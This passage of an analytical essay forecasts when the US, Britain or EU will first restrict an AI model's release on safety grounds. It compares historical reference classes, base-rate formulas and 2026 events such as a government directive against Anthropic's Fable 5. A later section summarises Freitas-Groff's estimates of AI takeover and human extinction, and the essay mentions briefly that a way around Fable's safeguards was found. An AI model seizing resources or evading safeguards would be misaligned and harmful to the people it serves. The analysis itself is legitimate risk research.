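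The study leaves open whether the starting reference classes caused the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups preferred different kinds of evidence, and people may form an opinion first and then find a class that supports it. Trust also seems to matter, since seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their estimates if prominent safety researchers became half as worried. For the worried group, this would have been one of the most informative events on the list.

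### Forecasters expected too little from AI

Forecasts of technical progress are easier to check. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the Institute scored the early questions that year, it reported that superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. It found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk.

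Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, a figure the companies passed by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

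These results count against the sceptics' assumption that things change slowly, at least for AI's abilities. They are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because most of the questions follow a single trend, and misjudging it would make all of those forecasts wrong. They also don't show that the worried group was right about governments, since a legislature can move as slowly as the sceptics' reference classes imply even if the technology it regulates changes faster. One worried participant lowered an estimate in 2023 partly because both the EU and the United States seemed somewhat likely to adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the risk. The EU has since adopted a broad law, but Congress has not.

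If forecasters underestimate AI progress, the first broad law could come earlier or later than they expect. Lawmakers who relied on the superforecasters and aimed to have rules ready for an AI mathematician by 2035 would have been ten years late. But rapid progress can also cause alarm sooner, as it did after GPT-4, and a visible disaster might lead to a law within two to four years, as the crashes of 1929 and 2008 did.

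Rapid AI progress mostly makes harm harder to limit. Broad social media laws took between 11 and 15 years in the places that passed them. If developers replace their best models twice a year, a similar delay for AI would span 22 to 30 generations of models, each able to do damage that the previous one could not. Compliance would also suffer, since chip inspections could become obsolete before they begin.

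A forecaster who applies an older technology's delay unchanged to AI assumes that a year of delay does as much damage now as it did then. The scored forecasts suggest that a year does more damage now. Base rates for the harm test that come from slower technologies are therefore probably too optimistic for AI, even if those technologies are a fair guide to how long legislators take to act.

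## One AI governance forecast worked through each reference class

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The question is useful for comparing reference classes because a forecaster can check whether a government required prior approval in each of the five precedents.

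### The panel's forecast and its reasons

The forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters' median for 2030 was also 50%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts' figures imply that if no government has acted by 2028, there is a one-in-three chance that one will by 2030.

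Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which from August 2026 allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments need not act if companies hold back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

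The panel answered at an unusual time for American AI policy. In early May the government had signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it was reportedly considering compulsory clearance (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June offers developers a voluntary scheme, in which the government sees a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Nothing in the section creating the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

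### Two near misses in June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June, the day before the survey closed (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). That Friday, it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

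Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. As far as the company had seen, the method found only a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. It objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

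The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said that in future it would let federal authorities test its most capable models before release (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The directive did not count for the LEAP question, because the models were already public. If the letter had arrived on the Monday, the answer might have been "yes" before the survey closed.

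The second case is harder to judge. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request (Reuters). Government scientists tested the model, and OpenAI made what its chief executive called "many changes" before releasing it to the public on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

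Accounts differ on whether that was a restriction. A source described the government's decision as a green light, but a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official is formally right, but OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's best models off the market, so it may not have felt free to refuse. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch whether the government's actions on GPT-5.6 met the criteria. If a request that a company obeys is enough, the event happened about two weeks after the survey closed, but a forecaster who counts only binding orders still has to estimate whether it will happen.

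Events since then are mixed evidence. A "yes" would be much more likely if Congress passed September's draft Senate bill on blocking unsafe models, which would also let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). But the Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That day the White House announced its voluntary accord with six companies, which Basu sums up as an instruction to "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

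The question could also settle as "no" even if officials had held back a model, because the public might not find out. The White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement struck in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Staff at the government's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been told to report informally to the White House as well (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

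### The same event in the five precedents

To test the forecast question against the precedents, we have to reword it so that it applies to both reactors and websites. One version is whether, within ten years of the first public alarm, the American or British government or the EU required approval before anyone could first release or use the technology.

| Precedent | Alarm | Nearest requirement | Coding |
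|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 1945 | Federal licence for private reactors, 1954 | Yes |
| Biotechnology | 1973 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Yes |
| Finance | 1998 | None for new private derivatives | No |
| Internet | 1988–1997 | None for websites or most software | No |
| Social media | 2006–2010 | None for new platforms | No |

The nuclear case is probably coded correctly. AI companies are private, so the licences that private utilities needed are a closer comparison than the bombs that governments built without asking anyone's permission.

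Biotechnology is more doubtful, because the NIH guidelines bound only scientists with federal grants. The better argument for a "yes" is human insulin, the first medicine made by gene splicing. It needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration and got it in 1982, nine years after the alarm. Older drug laws required this approval and would have done so even if no biologist had ever worried about gene splicing. It still counts, because the question is only whether approval was compulsory.

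Finance counts as a "no" only if the alarm is Brooksley Born's 1998 warning about derivatives. Four years after the crash of 1929, Congress required companies to register most new securities with the government before selling them to the public. This was about half of an approval rule, because regulators could insist on honest disclosure but couldn't reject a share for being a bad investment. The Bubble Act of 1720 was a full approval rule, since it required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's consent.

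Encryption makes the internet awkward to code. In 1978, at the National Security Agency's request, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two privately invented encryption devices, then lifted them within months after protests. This is the closest historical parallel to what happened to Fable 5. Someone who sees AI models mainly as a security risk could reasonably base the internet's coding on encryption instead of websites, and get a "yes".

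The answer for social media is clearly "no". The nearest exception is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 but never launched because regulators in America and Europe opposed it. The announcement came thirteen years after the first American alarm about social media, and no law had required Facebook to ask regulators for permission.

Libra and the secrecy orders also show that a government can block one product without setting up an approval system for all of them. The event in the table is therefore harder to achieve than the one LEAP asked about, so the resulting rates are probably somewhat too low.

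### From codings to a probability

With *s* successes in *n* cases, one estimate of the rate is

(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

The formula adds half a success and half a failure to the observed cases, whereas Laplace's rule adds one of each. Statisticians derive it from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which assumes that, before any cases are observed, rates near 0% or 100% are more likely than rates in the middle. That seems about right for regulation, because governments tend to require approval for nearly every product of a certain kind, as with medicines, or for almost none, as with software.

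Two successes in five cases give 2.5/6, or 42%. A forecaster who thinks only nuclear technology and biotechnology resemble AI has two successes in two cases and gets 83%. One who prefers finance, the internet and social media has no successes in three cases and gets 13%. Laplace's rule would give 43%, 75% and 20% for the same three classes, so the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of reference class.

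| Choice | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All five precedents | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| Nuclear and biotechnology only | 2 of 2 | 83% |
| Finance, internet and social media only | 0 of 3 | 13% |
| Internet and social media merged | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Biotechnology recoded as "no" | 1 of 5 | 25% |
| Finance or the internet recoded as "yes" | 3 of 5 | 58% |
| Eight-year window, strict dates | 0 of 5 | 8% |
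| Weighted by features shared with AI | 1.5 of 5 | 33% |
| Nuclear weighted three times as heavily | 2.9 of 5 | 56% |

Merging the internet with social media is easy to defend, since Section 230 shielded both. Doing so gives exactly the panel's answer, but only by coincidence, so the match is not evidence for the merging or for the answer itself.

The eight-year window is roughly the time from the open letter of March 2023 to the end of 2030. The reactor licence and the approval of insulin both took nine years, so neither precedent falls within the window if those dates are used. If the 1946 ban on private reactors and the NIH guidelines count instead, both precedents fall within it and the estimate returns to 42%. Lengthening the window to fifteen years changes nothing, because the broad laws that came later, such as the Digital Services Act, don't require approval before release.

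The first set of weights is based on how many of seven features each precedent shares with AI. By a rough count, nuclear technology shares two, biotechnology three, finance one, the internet five and social media six. The two successes then get 5/17 of the weight, equal to about 1.5 cases out of five. Someone who thinks scarce inputs and military interest matter most might instead give nuclear technology triple weight, which would make their forecast 23 points higher.

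A forecaster can also leave the classes separate and average their estimates. The mean of 83% and 13% is 48%. It is higher than the 42% from the full count because the class with two cases now carries as much weight as the class with three. The alternative is to average odds, by multiplying them and taking the root. Those two estimates are odds of 5 and 1/7, so the pooled odds are

√(5 × 1/7) ≈ 0.85,

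or 46%. The two methods barely differ here, but they do when one estimate is tiny. Averaging 1% and 50% gives about 26%, while averaging their odds gives 9%.

Organisers could reduce some of this disagreement by giving every forecaster the same cases. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop on whether the American government would lead a project to build advanced AI. They showed six professional forecasters and five policy experts the same reference-class data on past innovations, but the participants still had to decide how much the data applied to AI.

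### A ten-year rate with four years left

The 42% covers ten years from the alarm. In December 2026 only about four years remain before the end of 2030, and the years since 2023 have passed without a binding order that counts. If the chance of one were the same every year, the probability for the remaining time would be

1 − (1 − 0.42)^(4.1/10) ≈ 20%.

This correction is larger than most of those in the table, and easy to forget. But it assumes a constant risk, and the risk has probably risen. Before June 2026, the American government had never asked a company to hold back an unreleased model. Within a month, it had restricted two companies' best models. The experts' dates also suggest a rising risk, since they imply a higher yearly chance after 2028 than before it.

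### Five histories, perhaps two cases' worth of evidence

The formula treats the five precedents as independent, but the three coded "no" are related. President Clinton signed Section 230 in 1996 and the law that exempted most private derivatives in 2000, at a time when both parties trusted markets to correct themselves. Social media companies grew up under Section 230, so all three codings partly reflect one period in American politics. Counting them as a single case leaves two successes in three, for which the formula gives 63%.

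Statisticians have a milder correction for cases that resemble each other. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the five precedents are worth 1.7 cases. The estimate hardly moves, from 42% to 44%, but its typical error grows from about 19 percentage points to 26. With twenty independent cases the error would be about 10 points. Nobody knows the true correlation, and 0.5 is only a guess, but the error is large even at zero.

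So it is hard to say that the panel's 50% conflicts with the precedents, or that it agrees with them in any interesting way.

### One adjustment for AI

Unlike with the precedents, officials can test a finished AI model for dangerous abilities before its public release, and the leading companies already let them. Nobody could have tested Facebook in 2004 for its effect on teenagers in 2015. If this difference doubles the odds of a restriction, 42% becomes 59%, and the 20% for the remaining four years becomes 33%.

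Doubling the odds is a judgement, and some of the panel would argue for lowering them. They would say that officials can get what they want through voluntary testing, so they never need to issue an order. Halving the odds would turn 42% into 26%. GPT-5.6 supports both readings, because the government intervened before release but without an order. Still, requests work only while companies agree to them. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted pulling Fable voluntarily before it received the directive. The next company to refuse might get its directive before launch, so an increase seems more likely than a decrease.

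A forecaster should make the adjustment only once, because Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, the testing agreements and the delay of GPT-5.6 are all responses to the same abilities, mainly skill at breaking into computers. Doubling the odds for each would count one piece of evidence three times and raise the forecast from 42% to 85%.

### If the rules also have to reduce harm

A restriction on release could come by 2030 and achieve little. If another developer publishes a similar model for download a few months later, the restriction will have delayed access by only those months. So a stricter version of the question is whether a binding rule came within ten years of the alarm and clearly reduced the harm it was aimed at.

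On that version, only nuclear technology still gets a "yes", for reactor licensing, though nobody knows how many accidents licensing prevented. Gene splicing fails because there was probably little harm to reduce. One success in five gives an estimate of 25%, and none gives 8%. Finance would also count as a success if we started from 1929, since deposit insurance ended most runs by small savers, and the estimate would go back up to 42%. The same precedent can therefore count as a failure or a success depending on which alarm we start from. All these figures are probably too high for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

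### Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction

The range is far wider for events that have never happened. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a nearly 1,700-fold difference, depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them.

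| Reference class | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0% | 67% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0% | 0.104% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% |

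Most of the worry comes from the first row, and within it from the large animals that died out after people arrived. The average for that class depends heavily on the method used. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, while the geometric mean is 0.524%, about a thirteenth as much. Because a geometric mean becomes zero if any figure is zero, Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next most extreme value. That is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on a technical choice.

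The row on inventions uses the same formula as the LEAP calculation and shows where the formula is weakest. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so *s* is zero and the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 81 individual inventions gives 0.61%, while counting seven broad categories gives 6.25%. Nearly all of the difference comes from how finely one divides the past. Laplace's rule would almost double both figures. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption and that the list of threatening inventions is subjective.

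Freitas-Groff also estimated that such an AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. That range is much narrower because there are real cases to measure, such as the share of land that humans use or of assets that companies and governments hold. Still, a government is only loosely comparable to a superhuman AI.

Critics might call the exercise reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This defence is fair and works better for the LEAP question than for extinction. Somebody who says 83% must believe that AI is like reactors and gene splicing and unlike software, and other people can dispute that belief. The average of Freitas-Groff's classes is harder to defend because the weights were intuitive.

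### Scored forecasts on AI laws

Few forecasts about AI laws have reached their deadlines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combines the predictions of many volunteers, asked whether the American government would enact a law that substantively regulated AI before 1 January 2026. In early December 2025 the crowd put the probability at 1%. One member had put it at 5% in June. Congress passed no such law, so the crowd's Brier score was 0.0002 and the member's was 0.005, both almost perfect. The crowd's forecast was easy because less than four weeks remained. The member's earlier forecast was more useful, but anyone who had noted that Congress had never passed a general AI law would have done about as well.

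A second question was whether there would be new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. The crowd's forecast fell from 56% at the end of July to 10% in early December, while one member stayed at 30%. If the answer is "no", as the crowd had come to expect, those forecasts score 0.63, 0.02 and 0.18 respectively. A president can change export controls without Congress, so the past gives less guidance than it did for the first question, and the crowd was much less sure. The LEAP question is more like this one, because the June 2026 directive was an export control and was issued without a vote.

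The LEAP forecast of 50% will eventually be scored too, but it will get 0.5 whatever happens. Someone who relied on nuclear technology and biotechnology, and said 83%, would score 0.06 if a government restricts a release in time and 1.39 if none does. Someone who chose the other three precedents, and said 13%, would score 1.53 if a government does and 0.03 if none does. One of them will get a very poor score either way, but a single question is little evidence of who chose the better precedents.
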